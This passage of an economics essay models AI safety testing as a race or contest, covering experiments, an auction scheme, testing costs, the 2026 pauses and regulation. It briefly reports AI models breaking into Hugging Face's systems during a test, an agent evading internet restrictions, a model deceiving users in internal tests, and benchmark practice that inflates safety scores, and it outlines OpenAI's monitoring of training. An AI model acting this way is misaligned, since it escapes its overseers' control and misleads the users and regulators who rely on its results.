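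The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied won 50 each. A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A careful player gave up 1.4 points a round even if they lost, so safety was an all-pay cost. The penalty for being unsafe was conditional, because a player who came second never faced it.

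Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted fewer unsafe choices with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but they found no difference. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task also didn't predict how often they chose the unsafe option. In the regressions, the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which was added later, made somewhat more unsafe choices than the other groups, but the caption to one of the paper's figures gives the opposite result.

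The rules of the game may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, a player facing a rival who always plays safe can win the whole prize instead of half by making one unsafe choice. That choice adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of losing everything when the maximum is 60 percent, and 10 points when it is 90 percent. A player who wants only a small lead therefore has nearly the same incentive to play unsafe in both groups.

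The rival's previous choice mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were about twice as high after the rival had made one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, rests on weaker evidence. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the relationship disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

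### Races played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven language models played the same game in two-player races, each against a copy of itself. The table compares their choices in the first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent |
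| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent |
| Humans | 56 percent |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73 percent |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83 percent |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people differed from one another much more than copies of most models did.

Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often models made unsafe choices. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the instructions described its company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the pattern reversed, with 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues warn that leading may not explain the reversal. Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so players who often make them tend to end up in front. Without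 that description, GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about 85 percent of the time in every position.

The wording of the instructions mattered far more than a player's position. Changing the executive from very cautious to very daring raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The results show how these models respond to particular instructions but are weak evidence about what companies would do.

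### Races between scientists

Scientists who want to publish first face a similar choice between speed and quality, with their careers at stake. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies this choice using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins and similar molecules. Each structure in the archive has objective measures of quality, so researchers can check whether competition made the work worse.

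In Hill and Stein's model, each scientist pays a cost at the start, as in Loury's race, and then decides how long to work. More time improves the result but gives a rival more chance to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them most. In the archive, structures that looked more promising beforehand did draw more competition, take less time and turn out worse.

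The race itself seems to have lowered the quality of promising structures. Those structures might be harder to work out, but difficulty alone wouldn't explain why scientists finished them faster. The pattern was also weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion for the period since the archive opened in 1971. The teams that raced would not pay that cost. An AI developer that rushes its tests could likewise leave others to pay to fix the faults it missed, but a faulty AI system may do harm before anyone can fix it.

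## When test spending buys safety

Skipping tests lowers total spending but makes the winning system more dangerous, so a regulator may want developers to spend more. The organiser in the basic model of *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) also wants more spending, because its benefit is the sum of the contestants' efforts.

Spending can also buy something useful that is worth less than it costs. Posner's example is American air travel when a federal agency kept fares high. Airlines couldn't compete on price, so they competed on service until the extra profit was gone. Passengers enjoyed the service but valued it at less than it cost, or the airlines would have offered it without the high fares. Posner makes an exception for things that a free market supplies too little of, such as inventions, because the hope of a monopoly can then attract the right amount of work.

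Whether safety falls under this exception depends on who suffers when a system fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build products on a supplier's language model and lose money whenever it fails. Competition makes these companies spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a safer product takes customers from rivals. If three or more companies sell very similar products, they may spend more than is best for companies and customers together. But that comparison leaves out direct harm to customers, and the model covers everyday errors such as bad legal advice, not catastrophes. The case for rewarding extra safety work is therefore strongest when the harm would fall mostly on people other than the developer.

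### An auction for safer systems

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Marco Bornstein and colleagues, proposes a way to make developers exceed a pass mark, which is known as over-compliance. The scheme, CIRCA (Compliance-Incentivized Regulatory-Centered Auction), has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a pass mark, a deadline, a launch date and a premium, such as a tax credit.
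2. Each developer works out what it would gain from launching its system, called the deployment value, and what the premium is worth to it. It knows its own values but only the distribution of its rivals' values.
3. Developers that take part spend money on making their systems safer and submit them. This spending is their bid, and they can't recover it.
4. The regulator rejects every system below the pass mark and pairs the others at random.
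5. Every system that passed may launch, and the safer system in each pair also earns the premium.

Under CIRCA, all compliant systems can launch on the same date, so a developer that meets the deadline gains nothing by finishing a week before its rivals. The developers compete only for the premium, which goes to half of those that pass.

CIRCA gives a developer a reason to spend more than the minimum, which a plain pass mark does not, because higher spending improves its chance of winning the premium. Let p be the price of passing, v the premium's value to a developer, and F(z) the probability that its randomly chosen partner values the premium at less than z. In equilibrium, developers that value the premium more spend more, so a developer that matches the spending of one with value z wins with probability F(z).

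Raising z slightly improves the chance of winning by f(z), the slope of F, for each unit of z. That improvement is worth v × f(z) to the developer. It has no reason to change its bid if the extra spending costs exactly that much when z equals v. Starting from the price of passing and adding up these steps gives

spending = p + ∫₀ᵛ z f(z) dz = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz.

The amount above p is the developer's chance of winning times the average value placed on the premium by the rivals it would beat.

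Bornstein and colleagues put all values on a scale from 0 to 1. In this invented example, 1 stands for $1,000 million and passing costs $500 million. A developer's total value, from deployment and the premium together, is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The premium's share of that total is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to half.

A developer that values deployment and the premium at $400 million each would lose $100 million under a plain pass mark, so it stays out. Under CIRCA, it has a 96 percent chance of winning the premium, and the rivals it would beat value the premium at $176 million on average. So it spends $169 million more than the minimum, or $669 million in total, and expects to gain $114 million.

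The table compares this developer with two others. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Deployment value | Premium's value | Plain pass mark: spending | Plain pass mark: gain | CIRCA: spending | CIRCA: expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 669 | 114 |
| 600 | 200 | 500 | 100 | 555 | 155 |
| 300 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third developer's two values add up to more than $500 million, but it stays out because it would have only a 69 percent chance of the premium and would expect to lose $113 million. Bornstein and colleagues include every developer whose combined value exceeds the price of passing when they derive F for this case, although more than a fifth of those developers would stay out by the same formulas. The amounts in the table are therefore approximate, since the rivals that actually enter would differ somewhat from the group used to derive F.

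### Where the reported gains come from

Bornstein and colleagues report that CIRCA raises compliance by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent compared with a plain pass mark. They calculated both figures from the model's formulas, using assumed distributions of values. They call these results empirical, but no developer or regulator took part.

The 20 percent is extra spending on safety, and safety itself rises by a smaller proportion if each improvement costs more than the last. The figure also depends on the price of passing. With the uniform distributions in the example, average spending is 19 percent above the minimum when passing costs $250 million and 12 percent when it costs $500 million. In a separate simulation of 100,000 auctions, a developer did worse when it departed from the formula while its rivals followed it. This result checks the mathematics but is not evidence of how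 companies would behave.

The comparison favours CIRCA because only CIRCA pays a premium. Suppose the regulator kept the plain pass mark and gave the same premium to a random half of the compliant developers. The developer in the first row would expect to make 400 + 200 − 500 = $100 million, so it would enter. It would still enter if passing cost $590 million. A regulator could therefore get much of the extra spending from this developer by raising the pass mark, without ranking developers, though a higher mark might keep others out.

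Valvassori Bolgè (2026) finds in *Optimal Large-Contest Design* that a lottery among contestants who meet a set standard produces the most total effort when there are very many contestants and the organiser can measure their performance accurately. Suppose a regulator has enough $100 million premiums for half of the developers, and that 100 units of testing cost $100 million while 71 units cost about $50 million. If the regulator rewards the best performers, half of the developers do 100 units and the others drop out, for an average of 50 units. If it draws winners from everyone who does 71 units, all the developers can take part and the average is 71.

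Rewarding the best performers works better when measurement is noisy enough. Safety scores may well be that noisy, which would support CIRCA's ranking, but an AI race has far fewer contestants than the model assumes. The best design also depends on whether the regulator cares about every system or only the safest one. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) shows that an organiser who wants the most effort from the strongest contestant should admit only two and give the whole reward to the winner. CIRCA also compares systems in pairs, but it doesn't limit entry.

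Someone also has to fund the premium, and Bornstein and colleagues don't compare its cost with the safety it buys. In the uniform example with a $500 million price, the developer that wins the premium values it at $254 million on average, while the two developers together spend $121 million above the minimum. The difference makes taking part more attractive but doesn't directly fund safety work. A premium such as faster review might cost the regulator much less than it is worth to the developer.

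### Measuring which system is safer

CIRCA assumes that a developer can always make its system safer by spending more, and that the same amount buys every developer the same safety. If developers differ in skill, the one that spends less may have the safer system.

Bornstein and colleagues tested the link between cost and safety on a classifier that labels photographs of faces by gender. They used the share of training data from a racial minority as a stand-in for cost. As that share rose from 5 to 50 percent, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4, though the rise from 5 to 10 percent hardly changed it. The result supports the assumption for one kind of fairness in one kind of system, but it doesn't show what a safer language model would cost.

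The regulator also needs a single score for each system. Bornstein and colleagues point to an index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that averages expert ratings in areas such as privacy, watermarking and resistance to attacks. Because the index is an average, a developer can offset weak protection against attackers by improving privacy, if that is cheaper. The regulator can give more serious risks more weight, but it then has to decide how much privacy is worth a given reduction in the risk of an attack.

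Finally, someone must measure the score honestly. Bornstein and colleagues leave the details to future work, but suggest that developers could give the regulator access to their models, with audits and legal penalties to discourage cheating. If private evaluators do the measuring, it matters how the government pays them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models evaluators that can invest in good tests or save the money, while developers watch what the evaluators do.

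Suppose good tests cost an evaluator 1 unit and the government pays 1.2 units for each unsafe developer it catches. Developers behave safely when they face a careful evaluator, so that evaluator catches nobody and loses 1 unit. A careless evaluator also catches nobody but breaks even. Evaluators therefore stop investing in good tests, and developers go back to behaving unsafely. If the government instead pays every evaluator 1.2 units and takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe system, a careful evaluator makes 0.2 units and a careless one makes nothing. This works only if the government has another way to discover what the evaluators missed.

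### When a loser's test is not wasted

Under CIRCA, a developer that misses the premium still launches its system, so its safety work protects its customers. A developer that comes second in a race may also sell the system it tested, as in the running example, and its test then protects its customers as the winner's does.

In the earlier example of a 20-week testing programme, the second half cost $50 million and reduced the expected harm from the winning system by $200 million. If the loser's system could do as much harm, the second half of its programme would be worth the cost as long as the system had at least a 25 percent chance of being sold. A sale is less likely if the winner takes most of the customers, or if the loser replaces the system with a newer one before launch.

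A test can also be useful when the system never goes on sale, because its findings may apply to other systems. Drug development offers evidence, since news of a rival's failed trial often becomes public. Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) examines drug projects that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. When a rival's drug for the same disease and based on the same technology failed, companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project. A failure with the same technology in a different disease made them 18 percent more likely to do so. A failure in the same disease with a different technology had no effect on average.

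Krieger estimates that if companies hadn't learned from rivals' failures, phase II trials would have run for 1,683 more project-quarters, or 3.7 percent longer in total. By that estimate, the learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. Some of the abandoned drugs might have worked, so not all of that money was necessarily saved. Projects in the final stage of trials responded less to rivals' failures, which suggests that early warnings are more useful.

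These results imply that a losing developer's findings are most useful to companies with similar systems. In Tsoy's model, safety data from a language model's supplier helps every company that uses the model, but less than data collected for the company's own product. For instance, if the value of the supplier's data grows with the square root of the number of examples, 10,000 of them are worth as much to each company as 100 of its own. Collecting them may still be worth the cost if hundreds of companies benefit, but the supplier may collect too few because it can't charge for the full benefit.

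A developer that loses the race may also reuse its testing methods. Suppose it spends $60 million building automated tests and $40 million running them on a system that it later abandons. If the same tests work on its next system, it needn't spend the $60 million again. Other developers could use the tests too, although a developer in a race has little reason to help its rivals pass faster. Rules for sharing results and tools could change that incentive.

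### When extra spending buys only a score

A reward for a higher safety score also rewards spending that improves the score without improving safety. Suppose $1 million of repairs raises a system's score by one point, while $1 million of practice on questions like the regulator's raises it by three. A developer that wants the premium will choose practice, and a rival that makes repairs instead will probably lose to it. If the developer in the first row of the table spends its extra $169 million on practice, its system is no safer than the minimum. The whole $169 million is then wasted, and a larger premium would increase the waste.

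CIRCA assumes that the developer and the regulator test on similar data, so that both measure the same level of safety. The more similar their questions are, the more a developer can gain by practising on its own set, even if the regulator keeps its questions secret and changes them often.

Repeated auctions could add to the waste. Bornstein and colleagues describe a version in which developers may submit the same system again after more training. A developer gets the deployment value only once but can win the premium several times, so it has a reason to submit a half-finished system whenever it might win. Each submission takes the regulator's time, even if the system has hardly changed. Bornstein and colleagues suggest limiting the number of submissions or auctions.

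Two developers with similar systems can also repeat each other's work, so the second test may reveal nothing new. The previous examples instead treated the second system as insurance in case the first failed. Suppose two systems share faults, and a $100 million test finds 80 percent of them. If the second developer uses the same method, it will probably find the same faults, leaving 20 percent hidden. If it uses a different method that also finds 80 percent but misses faults independently of the first, only 4 percent remain hidden once the developers compare results.

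The second test costs the same in either case. But when both developers must meet the same pass mark, each has a reason to choose the quickest method the regulator accepts, which is likely to be the same for both.

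## What AI safety testing costs and which part is sunk

The $100 million price of the test in the running example is invented. Real developers have published figures for parts of their safety work, but not enough to work out the price of a full programme. These figures suggest that the tests are fairly cheap for a large developer, and that weeks of waiting for results can cost much more.

### Running the tests

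The cost of an automated benchmark depends mostly on how much computing power the tested system needs to complete it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives estimates at April 2025 prices. Cybench, a set of hacking problems, cost $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The hardest level of GAIA, which tests AI assistants, cost $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and $9.37 on DeepSeek-R1, a 135-fold difference for the same questions.

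It costs more to test agents, AI systems that work through long tasks with software tools. daily.dev's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a short summary page, reports that one project spent $40,000 on 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a reliable result can take eight times as many runs, which would raise the cost to about $36,000 per model. Testers can shrink a question-and-answer benchmark to a hundredth of its size and still rank models correctly, but an agent benchmark only to between a third and a half.

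Such sums are a problem mainly for outsiders. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that running one programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, costs thousands of dollars on some models, and warns that small academic groups may struggle to pay. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, testing new capabilities thoroughly and promptly may cost millions of dollars a year.

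Some tests also need expensive materials. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. The tested models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A hypothetical benchmark with 20 of these flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

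### Staff and public institutes

Staff probably cost a developer more than benchmarks do. In late 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of employees from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and it is now moving well over 100, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. If each costs $1 million a year, an invented figure, 100 people would cost $25 million for three months. Those 100 would be about 2 percent of Anthropic's workforce, which Zvi Mowshowitz puts at about 5,300 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's stock market listing filing.

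The budgets of public testing institutes are easier to find. DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, allotted the country's AI Security Institute £66 million (about $88 million) for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026.

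The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

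These budgets cover research as well as testing, and work on many companies' models, so they don't give the cost of a single test. But $100 million looks high for the direct cost of one test, because the British institute ran for a year on less than that.

### Beside training and revenue

Even a $100 million test would be a modest expense for a leading developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and may cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027.

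Training a single model is also only part of a developer's spending. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, and Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. This last figure includes safety tests but doesn't list them separately. A $100 million test would be less than 2 percent of that amount.

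OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The same test would have added 0.3 percent to those costs, so if developers skimp on tests, their price is unlikely to be the main reason.

### How long the tests last

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's account of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the tests, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and the City AM article both link the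 change to competition, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of.

OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety and pointed to its automated tools. Automation could let a company do the same checks in less time, so shorter tests are not always worse. But some OpenAI researchers said that the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. If they are right, its testing got worse, whatever the tools could do.

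Outside testers had the same complaint in July 2026, and some told Axios that they now got days to test instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model, with a limit on requests, so they can't make up for lost time by testing faster. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, traced these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them.

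### The pauses of 2026

While the time for tests before release was shrinking, the two leading American developers stopped work for safety reasons several times.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Some training of models intended for release | Two weeks, announced in August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
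| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in late September |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a safety test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and rebuilt the computer systems in which it trains and tests models. OpenAI admits to "great cost and delays" but gives no dollar figure.

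The September pause began after an AI agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). In a separate case, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks, but in internal tests the model deceived users more often than its predecessor did. By November, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

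No particular incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. For a leader three months ahead, six weeks is about half the lead. Amodei also wrote of "costly delays" to launches, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

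Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical. Only Anthropic can confirm the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the training run's original date or will see when it starts. Anthropic also kept selling new models that autumn, including Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which hardly suggests that investors expected a large loss, though index funds had to buy the stock that day. Tech Trenches still accepts that a delay took place, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in its filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

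The Mythos delay probably cost more. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back. A company loses sales immediately when it keeps a finished model off the market, but if it starts training late, it loses sales only when the next model comes out late.

### What a week of delay costs

Published revenue allows a rough estimate of the cost of delay. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to media reports, $16.8 billion in the third, or about $1.29 billion a week in the third quarter. Anthropic would lose that much only if it had to stop selling altogether. A company that delays a new model can still sell its old ones, so it loses only revenue growth.

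Between the two quarters, average weekly revenue rose by $400 million over 13 weeks, or about $31 million each week. If a one-week delay pushes this growth back by a week and the company catches up after 13 weeks, it loses about $31 million a week in revenue until then, or $400 million in total. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for computing to serve customers, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, the lost profit would be $264 million.

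That figure assumes that all growth comes from the new model. If only a quarter of it does, a week's delay costs $66 million. Nobody outside the company knows the actual share, but it isn't zero. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that compared badly with OpenAI's. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing its limit, in which case a late model would cost the company less.

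At $66 million a week, ten or eleven days of delay cost about as much as the $100 million test. A six-month delay for testing, as with GPT-4, would cost a company of Anthropic's present size about $1.7 billion. This estimate is rough because the loss may not grow in proportion to the delay. Still, it shows why a fast-growing company finds long tests harder to accept every year, even if the tests themselves don't get more expensive.

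Idle computing power may add to the cost of safety testing. Mowshowitz quotes a report that most of Anthropic's long-term computing contracts cannot be cancelled, so the company pays for the machines whether or not it uses them. Training, research and internal use cost at least $228 million a week in the first half of 2026. A delay that left a tenth of those machines idle would waste about $23 million a week. The real waste is probably smaller, since Anthropic had more customer demand than it could serve and smaller research projects continued during the delay.

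None of these estimates includes the loss of first place. In the race models, a slower developer already has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so adding the lost prize to the cost of delay would count it twice. Part of a delayed developer's loss is a transfer to rivals, because some of its customers buy from them in the meantime.

### Costs before launch and costs after it

A developer pays for evaluations, red-teaming and outside audits before it knows whether it will be first, or whether it will have anything to sell. OpenAI, for example, paid to train and test GPT-6.1 Astra, then earned nothing from releasing it. But Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the company hopes to use the same base model, which comes from the first and usually most expensive stage of training, for later versions of GPT-6. The money spent on the abandoned version's final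 training and tests is sunk, but much of the earlier spending is not.

Developers now do more safety work during training, when the outcome of the race is further away. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, wrote on X that a capable model with the wrong goals will do harm during training or internal tests, so a check just before launch comes too late. If developers and regulators accept this argument, a larger share of safety spending will be sunk.

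OpenAI's monitoring costs fall mostly in this early stage, so a developer that lost the race would have paid them too. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. This adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. In August the company required it for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of its stronger models, and for any other use of Astra with tools.

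Similar safeguards for customers have a conditional cost, because a filter that screens requests uses computing power only when someone sends one. Its running cost therefore grows with sales. If OpenAI's 20 percent also applied to customers' use, a company with Anthropic's serving costs would have paid $476 million for these safeguards in the first half of 2026. At 2 percent, it would have paid $48 million. Filters may well cost less than investigations of agents in training, because they don't need to reconstruct everything an agent has done.

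The cost of building a filter, however, comes before launch. Anthropic is holding back new models until its misuse filters are good enough, so it has already paid its engineers and delayed those models before the filters have screened any customer requests.

Incident reports and legal claims also come mostly after launch, because more people use the system and more can go wrong. But these costs don't depend entirely on launch either. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and a developer could owe damages for such an accident even if it never sold the model.

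Legal duties can also create both sunk and avoidable costs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under a Californian law and the EU's AI Act. The risk assessments it describes apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally. A developer that never releases its system would avoid part of this work, but one that plans to release can hardly leave the whole assessment until after launch.

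### A low and a high estimate

These figures are enough for an illustrative estimate of the sunk fraction. Suppose two developers of roughly Anthropic's size each prepare a new model. The inputs are a mix of published and invented figures.

- Tests and outside evaluators cost $10 million, an invented figure.
- One hundred safety staff work for three months at the invented rate of $1 million a year each, for a total of $25 million.
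- Monitoring during training costs $40 million. This is OpenAI's 20 percent, applied to an invented $200 million worth of computing.
- Each week of delay costs $66 million in lost profit.
- The winner's new model accounts for half of Anthropic's serving costs over six months, or $1,190 million.
- Incidents and legal claims after launch cost $20 million, also invented.

In the low case, tests delay the launch by one week. Only the winner loses sales, because the loser's model is not fit to sell that week. Filters add 20 percent to the cost of serving customers. In the high case, tests delay the launch by four weeks, and filters add 2 percent. Both developers lose sales, because each has a finished model it could otherwise have sold. In both cases, the loser launches nothing after the race. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

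| Cost | Low case: winner | Low case: loser | High case: winner | High case: loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and outside evaluators | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety staff | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Monitoring during training | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Profit lost through delay | 66 | 0 | 264 | 264 |
| Filters for customers | 238 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Incidents and legal claims | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 399 | 75 | 383 | 339 |

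The sunk fraction, which is the loser's total cost divided by the winner's, is 0.19 in the low case and 0.89 in the high case. Excluding delay lowers the high case to 0.63, because the winner still has to pay for filters and incidents.

The low case also depends on the loser staying out of the market. In the running example, the loser still earns $500 million before testing costs, a third of what the winner earns. If it also has a third of the winner's customers and a third of the winner's costs that depend on customers, it pays another $108 million. The sunk fraction in the low case then rises from 0.19 to 0.46.

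### Which race the estimates fit

Siegel's model of partly sunk costs gives the effect of these fractions in a decisive race, but the lottery model needs a small extension to include them. Suppose both developers bid x, and a loser pays only the fraction s of its bid. A developer then gains V − (1 − s)x by winning rather than losing. Bidding an extra dollar raises its chance of winning by 1/(4x) and costs (1 + s)/2 dollars on average, since each developer wins half the time. The expected gain from that dollar equals its expected cost when x = V/(3 + s). This gives the all-pay budget of $250 million when s = 1 and the winner-pays pledge of $333 million when s = 0.

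The table rounds the two estimates to 0.2 and 0.9. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Race between two developers | Total spending at 0.2 | Losers' spending at 0.2 | Total spending at 0.9 | Losers' spending at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive, both prizes 1,000 | 1,000 | 124 | 1,000 | 316 |
| Decisive, prizes of 1,000 and 600 | 517 | 37 | 482 | 113 |
| Lottery, both prizes 1,000 | 375 | 63 | 487 | 231 |

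At a sunk fraction of 0.9, the all-pay model fits every row. Total spending is within 3 percent of the pure all-pay result, and losers' spending is within about 8 percent.

In the low case, neither the all-pay nor the winner-pays model fits every race. In the decisive race with unequal prizes, total spending of $517 million is closer to the all-pay total of $480 million than to the winner-pays total of $600 million. In the lottery, total spending of $375 million is much closer to the winner-pays total of $333 million than to the all-pay total of $500 million. Predicting total spending therefore requires knowing how much luck matters as well as how much of the cost is sunk. Losers' spending, by contrast, is much lower in all three races when the sunk fraction is 0.2.

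Only part of the safety bill helps a developer win, although these models treat all of it that way. A larger staff budget may speed up a test, but a filter that runs after launch helps a developer win only if the developer promised it in advance, as in a winner-pays contest. If developers can't compete by promising filters, the cost of the filters reduces the value of winning. In the low case, the winner's $238 million for filters would cut a $1,000 million prize to $762 million, and almost all the money developers spend to win it would be sunk. The all-pay model would then fit the low case too, but with a smaller prize.

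### What the next model inherits

A losing developer can reuse more than its automated tests. Staff who have tested one model know more when they test the next. The secure computer systems that OpenAI and Anthropic built in 2026 can also hold later models, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems that it won't have to fix again. A developer may not have to write all its tests itself. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* describes a shared collection of tests that anyone can run on a new model.

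Other purchases lose their value quickly. A benchmark stops being useful when every model gets nearly full marks, and companies may have trained their models on its questions. Cisco built a new internal benchmark for its security models because it had no better way to measure what they could do. The test that EquiStamp described uses unpublished software flaws, which would be worth little once someone published or repaired them. Even a test that remains useful may cost more to run on a newer model, as the prices for GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 suggest.

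Suppose half of the $75 million that each developer spends on tests, staff and monitoring during training will also serve its next model. That half is not used up, so it drops out of both totals. The sunk fraction falls from 0.19 to 0.10 in the low case, but only from 0.89 to 0.87 in the high case, where most of the cost is four weeks of lost sales that the developer cannot recover.

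## Whether only the first to pass gets the market

The loser's costs and the size of the prize both depend partly on whether the loser can still sell its system. The first developer to pass would have the market to itself only if the law shut out later systems or if customers had no reason to buy them.

### What the law allows

The main AI rules in the European Union and the United States apply to each developer separately, and none of the published ones limits how many developers may sell.

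The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to get approval before launch. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Withdrawing one model would leave its rivals on sale.

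American state laws require even less before a release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments, but it sets no safety standard that the model must meet. In June 2025 the New York legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm but allowed any number of safe ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law.

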